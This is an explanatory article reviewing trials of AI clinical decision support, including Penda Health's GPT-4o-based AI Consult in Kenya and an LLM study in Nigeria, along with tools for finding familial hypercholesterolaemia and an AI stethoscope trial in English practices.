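Even with a complete history, a clinician can make the wrong diagnosis or prescribe the wrong medicine. Some of the best evidence on whether AI advice prevents this comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Researchers tested its decision support tool, AI Consult, in two studies in 2025. In the first, clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors, the result Topol cites. In the second, researchers counted what went wrong for patients over the following two weeks and found no clear difference between those whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians did not.

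Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and an internship. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which is about the pace of an English GP.

### How AI Consult checks a note

Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow box on her screen showed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have sent him home on any other day.

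*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The record has separate boxes for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time a clinician fills in a box and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of what counts as serious. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action within about three seconds.

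A green tick means the model has found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert, for a problem that could endanger the patient, pops up and stays until she acknowledges it. She doesn't have to change anything, but if she does, the software checks the note again.

An earlier version worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and many didn't click it. Penda also tried checking the note when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

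In testing, Penda's tool gave too many red alerts about questions that clinicians hadn't asked when taking the history. The questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the clinicians' practice too much, so Penda raised the threshold for these alerts. A tool with the same settings probably wouldn't interrupt Colin's doctor to point out that she hadn't asked about his father.

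### Fewer errors in the notes

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, across 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the results.

OpenAI recruited 108 doctors from around the world, including 29 from Kenya, to count errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors read the visit notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from one to five. A score of one or two counted as a clinically meaningful error.

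After a first month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Allen's figure for clinical errors in England was 4% of consultations. The two studies defined errors differently, so we can't read the gap as a difference in quality, but a tool that catches errors can prevent more of them where they are common.

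The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. For diagnostic errors, their kappa was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At these error rates, that means two doctors reading the same note agreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real benefit than to create a false one, because it affects both groups equally.

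A more serious problem is that the doctors rating the care judged only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If the tool reminded a clinician to write down a question she had already asked, the raters would count one fewer error even though the patient's care was the same. This seems most likely for history-taking errors, which fell by 32%, far more than any other kind.

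When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had access to AI were no better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered. Patients may also be poor judges of whether they got the right treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for care (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

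### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, was a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. It began four days after the first study ended and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Independent funders paid for the trial, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

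The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult. This is cluster randomisation, in which each officer's patients form a cluster. If officers had used the tool for only some of their patients, they would have applied what they learned from it to the others, and its effect would have looked smaller than it was.

This design requires a larger trial. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, because she may be unusually careful or careless with all of them. A hundred patients of one officer therefore provide less information than a hundred who each saw a different officer. To allow for this, Agweyu and colleagues planned for one and a half times as many patients as they would otherwise have needed.

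Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which cases met this definition.

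Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no difference.

### How the adjusted result can favour AI

The odds of treatment failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 favours AI. The unadjusted odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or about 1.08. Adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, it is 0.77.

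Adjustment can reverse a result when the two groups worked in different places. Suppose there are two clinics, one with much sicker patients, and most of the officers with AI happen to work there:

| Invented example | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
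| Both clinics together | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

AI has better results at each clinic but worse results overall, because its patients were sicker to begin with. An adjusted analysis compares results within each clinic, where the patients are more alike.

The Kenyan groups were split unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the raw comparison made AI look worse than it was. The adjustment also stops a few officers with many failures from dominating the result.

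The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That describes the adjusted estimate fairly, but readers might not guess that the AI group had more failures in total. Agweyu and colleagues write that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a little too strong, since the interval doesn't rule out a reduction.

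The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Using the model cost about four US cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, preventing one failure cost about $8, excluding the cost of the rest of the system. At that price, a benefit could be well worth having even if it was too small for the trial to confirm.

### What changed and what didn't

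The family doctors also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher for visits with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. These results support the earlier study's main finding, and they come from local reviewers whom OpenAI had not selected.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Unlike the Chinese chatbot, AI Consult didn't save time, but it didn't seem to add much either. In the earlier study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on visits with AI and 13.0 on visits without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool had checked the note many times. If the extra time comes from acting on advice, the unchanged 11 minutes may partly mean that clinicians didn't act on much of it.

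The result for high blood pressure is the most relevant to Colin because high blood pressure, like high cholesterol, usually causes no symptoms. Officers with AI newly diagnosed it in 132 of 2,799 adults (4.7%), and those without AI in 153 of 2,783 (5.5%). The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that AI helped officers find more cases. Officers with AI also classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). The researchers suggest that AI had helped to identify some of the other patients as already having diabetes.

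Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without AI died or were admitted to hospital. The reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. These numbers are far too small to show whether the tool prevents serious harm or occasionally causes it.

### Too few failures, too short a time

AI Consult may have helped patients in ways the trial couldn't detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any tool. Detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

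Many patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a fever or an infection. Mateen's colleague Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. Misdiagnosing a cold may therefore do no measurable harm.

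Two weeks is also too short to see many of the benefits of good primary care. If a tool led Colin's doctor to find and treat high cholesterol, he might avoid a heart attack at 55, but a telephone call after 14 days would record no benefit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general trade-off between outcomes that researchers can link more clearly to an LLM and outcomes that mean more to patients, such as deaths.

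These are good reasons not to conclude that AI advice is useless, but they would apply equally to a tool that did nothing. The case for a benefit therefore still depends on the better notes.

### Better notes or better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care, in a study of 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker, who had less training than a doctor, saw each patient and wrote a plan, which they could then revise after an LLM commented on it. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

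The health workers seemed to find the advice useful. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered this by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The share of plans missing a medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. When checked against laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections, the revised plans didn't detect significantly more cases.

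Other doctors, from a university and its teaching hospital, then reviewed the written plans for 59 of these patients, whom they had only read about. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only four points, which again may have been chance. Both Penda studies found better diagnoses and treatment, but they also relied on reviewers who had only read about the patients.

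Abaluck and colleagues offer another explanation, which is more favourable to the LLM. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The university doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term value of treating it, or the on-site doctors may have known that a particular patient wouldn't keep up a more aggressive treatment. The 59 patients were also not typical, because the researchers chose them for their high or changed harm ratings. Still, the study is a good reason to give less weight to the improvement in Penda's notes, but not to ignore it.

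### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

AI advice can't help if clinicians don't act on it. The family doctors in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% (232 cases). The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of those the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

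In the first weeks of the 2025 study, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. Penda then made the alerts faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those with AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. The estimated cut in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could be chance, to 13% afterwards. The trial had no added incentives to follow the advice, so it is a better guide to what would happen if a health service simply switched on such a tool.

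During that first month, an infant with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the alerts didn't yet appear reliably.

Clinicians can also trust AI too much. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to click to get advice from GPT-4o. Of the responses, 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians adopted 58% of the potentially harmful advice at least partly, but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

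There is a less alarming explanation for some of clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgement, and that in most of them the model's advice had left something out or supported a mistake already in the clinician's note. If the advice supports a clinician's original plan and she carries on with it, she will appear to have followed harmful advice. She has to change her plan to follow the advice only when the advice differs from it.

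A small randomised trial in Pakistan provides more direct evidence of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors on invented cases in summer 2025, with optional advice from an LLM. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, and about 70% chose to consult the LLM, GPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose advice was sound. Because the errors were artificial and no patient was present, the trial doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, but it suggests that training alone isn't enough protection.

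Allen's hope for decision support depends on doctors accepting good advice and rejecting the rest. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring their plans closer to the doctor's. Coaching people to follow more alerts would help where the advice is nearly always right, as Penda's red alerts were, but it wouldn't teach them to recognise when the advice is wrong.

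### What a stronger model would change

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable and could detect errors that GPT-4o missed. In the 2025 study, doctors found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where AI Consult's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where its final verdict on the treatment was green. Some of these may reflect disagreement between raters, but the rates leave considerable room for improvement.

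A better model should also make fewer mistakes. In the 2024 records, GPT-4o misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It sometimes recommended tests or medicines that the clinics didn't have. Njeri told NPR that the advice is seldom wrong and that she finds it helpful about half the time. If more of it were useful, clinicians might pay closer attention. Speed would matter too, since Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models so that clinicians would get advice in time to act on it.

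Reviewers judged 92% of the red alerts appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 20%. Making every alert perfect would therefore improve only the other 8%. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five other models, including OpenAI's o3, with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Such tests are good for comparing the quality of advice, but they can't show whether clinicians will follow it when patients are waiting.

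Even a stronger model would depend on what the clinician writes down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their LLM the doctor's record of symptoms instead of the health worker's, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

AI advice also cannot replace follow-up such as testing. Only about one in 20 of the Kenyan patients whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes were tested for it, whether or not the clinicians had AI.

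English GPs have more training than Kenyan clinical officers, so the same tool might find fewer errors to correct. Richard Riley, another of the trial's researchers, says its results need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. But an English tool could search a record that goes back decades. It might flag Colin's missing cholesterol test even if his doctor has typed only about his knee.

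## Missed high cholesterol as a test case

Even if a tool flagged Colin's missing cholesterol test, someone would still have to invite him for one, and he would have to turn up. A clinician would then have to read the result, judge his risk of heart disease and offer treatment if he needed it. Colin would have to take the tablets and come back for another test. High cholesterol causes no symptoms, so a failure at any of these steps can go unnoticed until he has a heart attack.

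### Getting people to a blood test

England's main programme for finding people like Colin is the NHS Health Check. According to *NHS Health Check quarterly statistics*, it is for people aged 40 to 74 who haven't been diagnosed with the conditions it aims to prevent, such as heart disease and diabetes. Colin has been in that age range for seven years.

Most people invited to an NHS Health Check don't attend. Briah, in *Uptake for NHS health checks hits lowest level in over a decade*, reports that 3.8 million people were invited in 2025/26 and 1.32 million (35%) attended, down from 38% the year before and 49% in 2013/14. British Heart Foundation's *Most people who miss NHS Health Checks are in their forties* (2026) reports a study of almost a million people in which those in their forties made up three-quarters of non-attenders. This is partly because many eligible people are in their forties,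 but it makes Colin typical of those who miss the check.

An algorithm that reads blood results can't help the 2.48 million people who didn't come. The NHS is trying to reach such people without relying on AI, by offering the test in places they already go, such as a pharmacy Colin could visit on his way home from the warehouse. NHS England's *High-street pharmacies to launch seven-minute cholesterol checks* (2026) announces that about 100 pharmacies will offer a finger-prick test to people aged 40 to 84 who haven't had a blood test in the past year.

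In an earlier pilot in north London, 61 pharmacies tested 2,493 people in 15 months, or fewer than three a month per pharmacy. About 19%, or roughly 470 people, were suitable for drug treatment, and 88 started on statins, the usual cholesterol-lowering drugs. Some of the others may have declined, and some may have started later, since pharmacies also referred people to their GP. Still, the gap suggests that a quick test and a prompt result don't guarantee treatment.

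### A raised result is not a reason to treat

If Colin had the test and his cholesterol was raised, that would be typical for his age. Health Survey for England's *Adults' health* found raised cholesterol in 48% of adults in 2024, and in 65% of men aged 45 to 54. The survey counts total cholesterol of 5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) or more as raised. The share varies considerably from year to year, and National Centre for Social Research (2024) gives 43% for 2019 and 53% for 2022.

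Total cholesterol includes HDL cholesterol, which is beneficial because it carries cholesterol away from the arteries. The survey therefore also divides the total by the HDL level and treats a ratio of 6 or more as high risk. Only 5% of adults had a ratio that high (9% of those aged 45 to 54), although nearly half had raised total cholesterol.

Before deciding on treatment, doctors usually combine cholesterol with age, blood pressure, smoking and other factors to estimate the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. A non-smoker of 47 with a cholesterol of 5.4 may need only advice about diet and exercise, while a smoker of 68 with the same result may well benefit from a statin. Software has calculated this risk for years without an LLM, but someone still has to measure the patient's blood pressure and ask about smoking.

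This approach works badly for familial hypercholesterolaemia (FH), an inherited condition that causes high cholesterol from birth and affects about 1 person in 250. A 35-year-old with FH may have a low estimated risk because of their age, even though their arteries have been exposed to high cholesterol for 35 years. Weng, Kai and colleagues (2019) write in *Detection of familial hypercholesterolaemia* that routine risk assessment doesn't identify people with FH effectively. They estimate that 320,000 people in the UK have it and that more than 80% of them don't know. Without treatment, about half of men with FH develop heart disease by the age of 50. Strong cholesterol-lowering drugs can halve deaths from it.

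Most men who have a heart attack at 50, as Colin's father did, don't have FH. But if his father had it, Colin had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it.

### How FAMCAT scores a record

FAMCAT, the Familial Hypercholesterolaemia Case Ascertainment Tool, searches GP records for people who may have FH. Researchers at the University of Nottingham developed it from the records of almost three million British patients.

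FAMCAT uses ten facts about each patient: sex, age, the highest cholesterol result on record, triglycerides (another fat in the blood), any cholesterol-lowering drug taken at the time, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, and a family history of FH, heart attack or raised cholesterol. Diabetes and kidney disease make FH a less likely explanation for a high result because they can raise cholesterol by themselves. The drugs matter because a cholesterol of 7 is more suspicious in someone already taking a statin.

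The method is logistic regression, which is much older and simpler than an LLM. It gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the patient has FH, each *x* is a fact from the record, and each *b* is the weight the researchers estimated for it from patients whose diagnosis they knew. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so adding a weight multiplies the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. An extremely high cholesterol result multiplies them by 20 and a family history of heart attack doubles them, giving odds of 40 to 1,000, or a probability of about 4%. If he also has diabetes, which halves the odds, the probability falls to about 2%.

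A practice can run this calculation on every suitable record without using any consultation time, which is an advantage over most of the tools that advocates propose. But FAMCAT needs a cholesterol result, so it can't score Colin. Researchers later tested it in 14 practices in the East Midlands, where fewer than half of the patients had a cholesterol result on record.

The family history is often missing too. Only 3.1% of the men in the study by Weng and colleagues had a family history of heart attack in their records, which must be far below the true figure. An intake chatbot that asked everyone about their parents could help. Suppose Colin's cholesterol was 7.8. English guidelines suggest looking for FH in people of 30 or over whose result is above 9, so he would fall below the threshold. But under the Simon Broome criteria, another standard set of rules, a result above 7.5 plus a parent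 with heart disease before 60 counts as possible FH, so knowing about his father would change what the doctor ought to do.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the length of the list

Three measures describe how well such a tool works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. This last measure matters most to a doctor looking at a list of flagged patients.

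In a practice with 10,000 patients, 40 of whom have familial hypercholesterolaemia (FH), a tool with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 32 of the 40 and miss eight. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,960, or about 100 people. The doctor would get a list of about 132 patients, 32 of them with FH, which is a positive predictive value of 24%. About three in four flags would be false alarms, even though the tool correctly rules out FH in 99% of the people who don't have it.

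If specificity drops to 95%, the tool wrongly flags about 500 people, and only 6% of those flagged have FH. The result also depends on how common the condition is. If the tool, with its original specificity, checked 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where one in five had FH, it would flag 1,600 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 95% of those flagged would have FH.

In an early test, Weng and colleagues ran FAMCAT on the records of 747,000 patients from 1,500 British practices. Given one patient with an FH diagnosis and one without, it scored the diagnosed patient higher 83% of the time. With a cut-off of 1 in 500, it flagged 84% of the diagnosed patients but also 40% of those without a diagnosis, about 300,000 people in total. If 1 in 250 people has FH, fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would have it.

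That test also relied on diagnoses already in the records. With more than 80% of cases undiagnosed, some of the people who seemed to be wrongly flagged probably had FH. A tool that is good at finding patients like those already diagnosed may also be less good at finding the ones doctors missed.

### Checking against a genetic test

Qureshi, Akyea and colleagues avoided this problem by offering patients a genetic test (*Comparing the performance of the novel FAMCAT algorithms and established case-finding criteria*, 2021). They analysed 260 people from the East Midlands practices who had no FH diagnosis, and found that 16 had a mutation that causes it. The laboratory staff didn't know the patients' scores.

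The researchers compared FAMCAT with FAMCAT 2, a newer version that also counts the patient's own early heart disease and uses exact ages and blood results instead of bands. They also tried three established methods. The Dutch score in the table gives points for cholesterol, personal and family history, and physical signs such as fatty lumps on the tendons.

| Method | People flagged | Of whom had FH | Share of the 16 cases found |
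|---|---|---|---|
| FAMCAT | 18 | 5 (28%) | 31% |
| FAMCAT 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 69% |
| Very high cholesterol alone | 25 | 7 (28%) | 44% |
| Dutch score | 17 | 6 (35%) | 38% |
| Simon Broome criteria | 80 | 9 (11%) | 56% |

FAMCAT 2 found the most cases from a fairly short list. It looks clearly better than the original FAMCAT, which did no better here than a simple search for very high cholesterol. But there were only 16 cases, so the confidence interval for the 69% that FAMCAT 2 found is wide, from 41% to 89%. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for both versions of FAMCAT using the same 260 people, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is.

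If a practice ran FAMCAT 2 on all its patients, probably fewer than 46% of those flagged would have FH. The original FAMCAT had already flagged most of the 260 people in this study as possible cases, so about 1 in 16 had FH, compared with 1 in 250 in the population. If FAMCAT 2 had the same sensitivity and specificity in the whole population, only about 5% of the people it flagged would have FH. The true figure is probably higher than 5%, because people with ordinary cholesterol are easier to rule out than the people in this study.

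### What machine learning adds

More complex models can find more cases, but they have drawbacks. Akyea, Qureshi and colleagues (2020), in *Performance and clinical utility of supervised machine-learning approaches in detecting familial hypercholesterolaemia*, tested five kinds of model on the records of four million British patients with a cholesterol result. Four of the five ranked patients about equally well, and better than logistic regression, but produced very different lists of patients.

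The researchers assumed that 2,640 patients in an average practice of 8,800 would have a cholesterol result. A deep learning model would flag 264 of them, while a model that combined the other four models would flag fewer than 20. If 1 in 250 has FH, the longer list would include seven or eight real cases and the shorter one about three, so the practice would review about 50 extra records for each extra case. At ten minutes a record, the longer list would take 44 hours and the shorter one about three.

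Akyea and colleagues lean towards the short list because of the workload. That is sensible for a busy practice, but the tool will then miss about 70% of cases. A practice with more staff could choose a longer list, so the number of cases AI finds depends partly on how many people are available to check its suggestions.

In the United States, the best-known model is FIND FH, which belongs to a patient charity now called the Family Heart Foundation. Myers, Knowles and colleagues (2019), in *Precision screening for familial hypercholesterolaemia*, trained it on 939 patients with FH and 83,136 presumed not to have it, from four large health systems. It uses diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory results, but not doctors' notes, so its data include family history only if someone has entered a code for it.

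FIND FH is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of simple checks, such as whether LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) is high and whether the patient takes a strong statin. Myers and colleagues used two forests in a row. The first selected the 75 most useful facts from more than 60,000 possible ones, and the second used those to make the prediction.

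Among patients held back from training, 85% of those FIND FH flagged had FH, and it found 45% of those who had it. The researchers then ran it on a national database of 170 million Americans, and it flagged 1.33 million. They estimate that about 1.3 million people in the country have undiagnosed FH. If FIND FH finds 45% of them, that is 585,000 at most, so more than half of the 1.33 million would be false alarms, which is inconsistent with the 15% in the held-back patients.

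Specialists reviewed 45 of the people flagged in the national database and thought 87% of them deserved a proper assessment for FH. In a separate health system in Oregon, the figure was 77% of 103 people. However, a patient counted towards these figures if any one of four methods rated FH as at least "possible". Only flagged patients were reviewed, so we can't tell how many other patients would have met the same standard.

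### From 2,167 patients to 46 diagnoses

*The Family Heart Foundation™ Flag, Identify, Network, Deliver—Familial Hypercholesterolemia (FIND-FH™) Program* (MacDougall and Blike, 2024) reports that one large American health system, acting on FIND FH's results, identified 2,167 high-risk patients who were suitable to contact. Clinicians assessed 153 (7%) of them and diagnosed FH in 46.

We can infer little from the 46 diagnoses about how many of the other 2,014 people have FH, because the 153 who were assessed were not a random sample. People who respond to a letter about inherited heart disease may do so because a brother died young, which would make FH more common among them than among those who stayed away. Or the people with the worst family histories may be the most frightened of finding out, which would make it less common. Applying the 30% diagnosis rate to all 2,167 would give about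 650 people with FH, but that estimate could be too high or too low.

The foundation then worked more closely with five health systems. FIND FH searched about 1.85 million records and flagged 3,720 people. By 2024 clinicians had reviewed the records of 1,278 of those people and judged 628 (49%) unlikely to have FH. This is much closer to the rough estimate of more than half than to the 15% in the original test. Of the 650 people suitable to contact, 91 (14%) had come for an assessment, and 71 of those received a diagnosis.

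That looks better than the first attempt, but doctors had removed the unlikely cases before anyone was invited, and the 71 include people with only "possible" FH. The figures were also interim, and Amgen, which makes a cholesterol-lowering drug, paid for part of the work. In both programmes, most of the people clinicians wanted to see hadn't been assessed.

### The letter with the bills

In *A novel outreach approach for identification of familial hypercholesterolemia*, Forcino, Sturke and colleagues (2025) looked at why people don't respond. In 2023 and 2024, specialists at Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in the north-eastern United States, checked the records of patients FIND FH had flagged, told each patient's own doctor, and sent the patient a letter or an online message. If the patient neither booked nor declined an appointment, a specialist telephoned up to three times.

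The telephone calls worked best. One patient had put the letter with the bills and waited for someone to ring. Another put it aside because they were "afraid to face reality" but later answered a call. A third said that doctors don't normally telephone, so a call must be important. Most of the patients interviewed also told relatives about FH, which is inherited.

The specialists thought they couldn't keep this up because the calls took many more hours than they had expected. A leader in primary care didn't want to pass the job to the patients' own doctors either, and said a doctor would need to work 17 hours a day to follow every guideline. Advocates of more staff have a strong case here. FIND FH can search a million records, but a patient may need a conversation before acting on the result.

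Dartmouth's experience supports continuity less clearly. Before the programme began, members of the public said the invitation should come from their own doctor. Yet most patients who received one decided without talking to that doctor, and several preferred the specialist, whom they had never met, because she knew more about cholesterol. Only 19 patients gave interviews, and they weren't chosen to be typical. Still, a stranger with expertise and time to talk may do a well-defined job like this one very well. Rughani would probably consider it a technician's job, at least until the patient expresses fear.

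An LLM could perhaps make some of the calls, since current models can hold such conversations and aren't limited by staff hours. But patients seemed to respond partly because a doctor had taken the trouble to ring, and a call from an LLM may not have the same effect. A health system could test this by randomly assigning flagged patients to a letter, a call from an LLM or a call from a person.

### False alarms and overdiagnosis

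Overdiagnosis means correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false alarm, where further tests show that the patient doesn't have the condition. Further tests can't reveal overdiagnosis because the diagnosis is correct, so the patient may take tablets for decades without benefit.

False alarms for FH take up time, cause worry and sometimes cost money. One Dartmouth patient felt "a small amount of fear" and wondered how the programme had got his name, and others were upset by the cost of an extra blood test. But MacDougall and Blike report that several patients who didn't have FH had other conditions that called for treatment to lower their risk of heart disease.

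Whether an alarm was false can also depend on the definition of FH. *Applying implementation science to improve care for familial hypercholesterolemia* summarises studies in which doctors assessed people flagged by record searches. Between 18% and 36% met the clinical criteria for FH. Depending on the study, between 25% and 68% had a genetic variant that raises the risk of it. Someone with very high cholesterol and a worrying family history but no known mutation may need much the same treatment as someone with a mutation.

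Overdiagnosis is less of a worry with FH than with ordinary raised cholesterol, because so many people with untreated FH become ill. But the usual figures may overstate the risk for people found by a computer search. Doctors have tended to find FH in families where someone has already had an early heart attack, and families without one may have a milder form.

AI could easily do harm on a large scale if it were used to flag ordinary raised cholesterol. A tool that alerted the doctor to every result of 5 or more would flag 4,800 of every 10,000 adults tested. Many of them would have a low risk of heart disease, and the doctor would have to spend part of a ten-minute appointment explaining why the alert didn't matter. Doctors who see too many alerts may start to ignore them, including those for patients at higher risk, such as a man whose father had a heart attack at 50.

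None of these FH studies counted heart attacks, so they can't show how many a search of the records would prevent. The case for searching depends on good evidence that treatment works for people with FH, and on the assumption that the people found will take it.

### A stethoscope that few doctors used

FAMCAT doesn't need the doctor to do anything during a consultation, but the AI stethoscope tested in the TRICORDER trial does. While the doctor listens to the patient's heart, the stethoscope records 15 seconds of sound and electrical activity. Three algorithms, none of them LLMs, then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and heart valve disease.

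Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British practices to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients. Over the next year, practices with the stethoscope diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (interval 0.86 to 1.02). The best estimate is therefore a 6% lower rate of diagnosis, and the upper end of the interval is an increase of only 2%. In Kenya, too, AI Consult had not led officers to diagnose more high blood pressure.

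Doctors hardly used the stethoscope. The 972 clinicians who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each, equivalent to fewer than 2% of the patients registered with their practices. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the researchers found use fell in some practices because the device added steps and didn't connect well with the record system.

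The researchers also compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients at the other practices. Those examined with the stethoscope were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of the comparison group (interval 1.28 to 4.26), and with atrial fibrillation at 3.45 times the rate. News reports in 2025 led with figures like these before the full results appeared. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. It included only about half of the patients examined with the stethoscope, because the researchers couldn't link the records of the rest, and patients in the comparison group needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation.

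Doctors also chose which patients to examine, as planned in the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER): design and rationale*. A GP is more likely to listen to the heart of someone who is breathless or has swollen ankles, and that person is more likely to have heart failure to begin with. Matching patients by age and past illness wouldn't remove this difference. The randomised result shows only that giving the stethoscope to practices didn't help, so it may still help when doctors use it.

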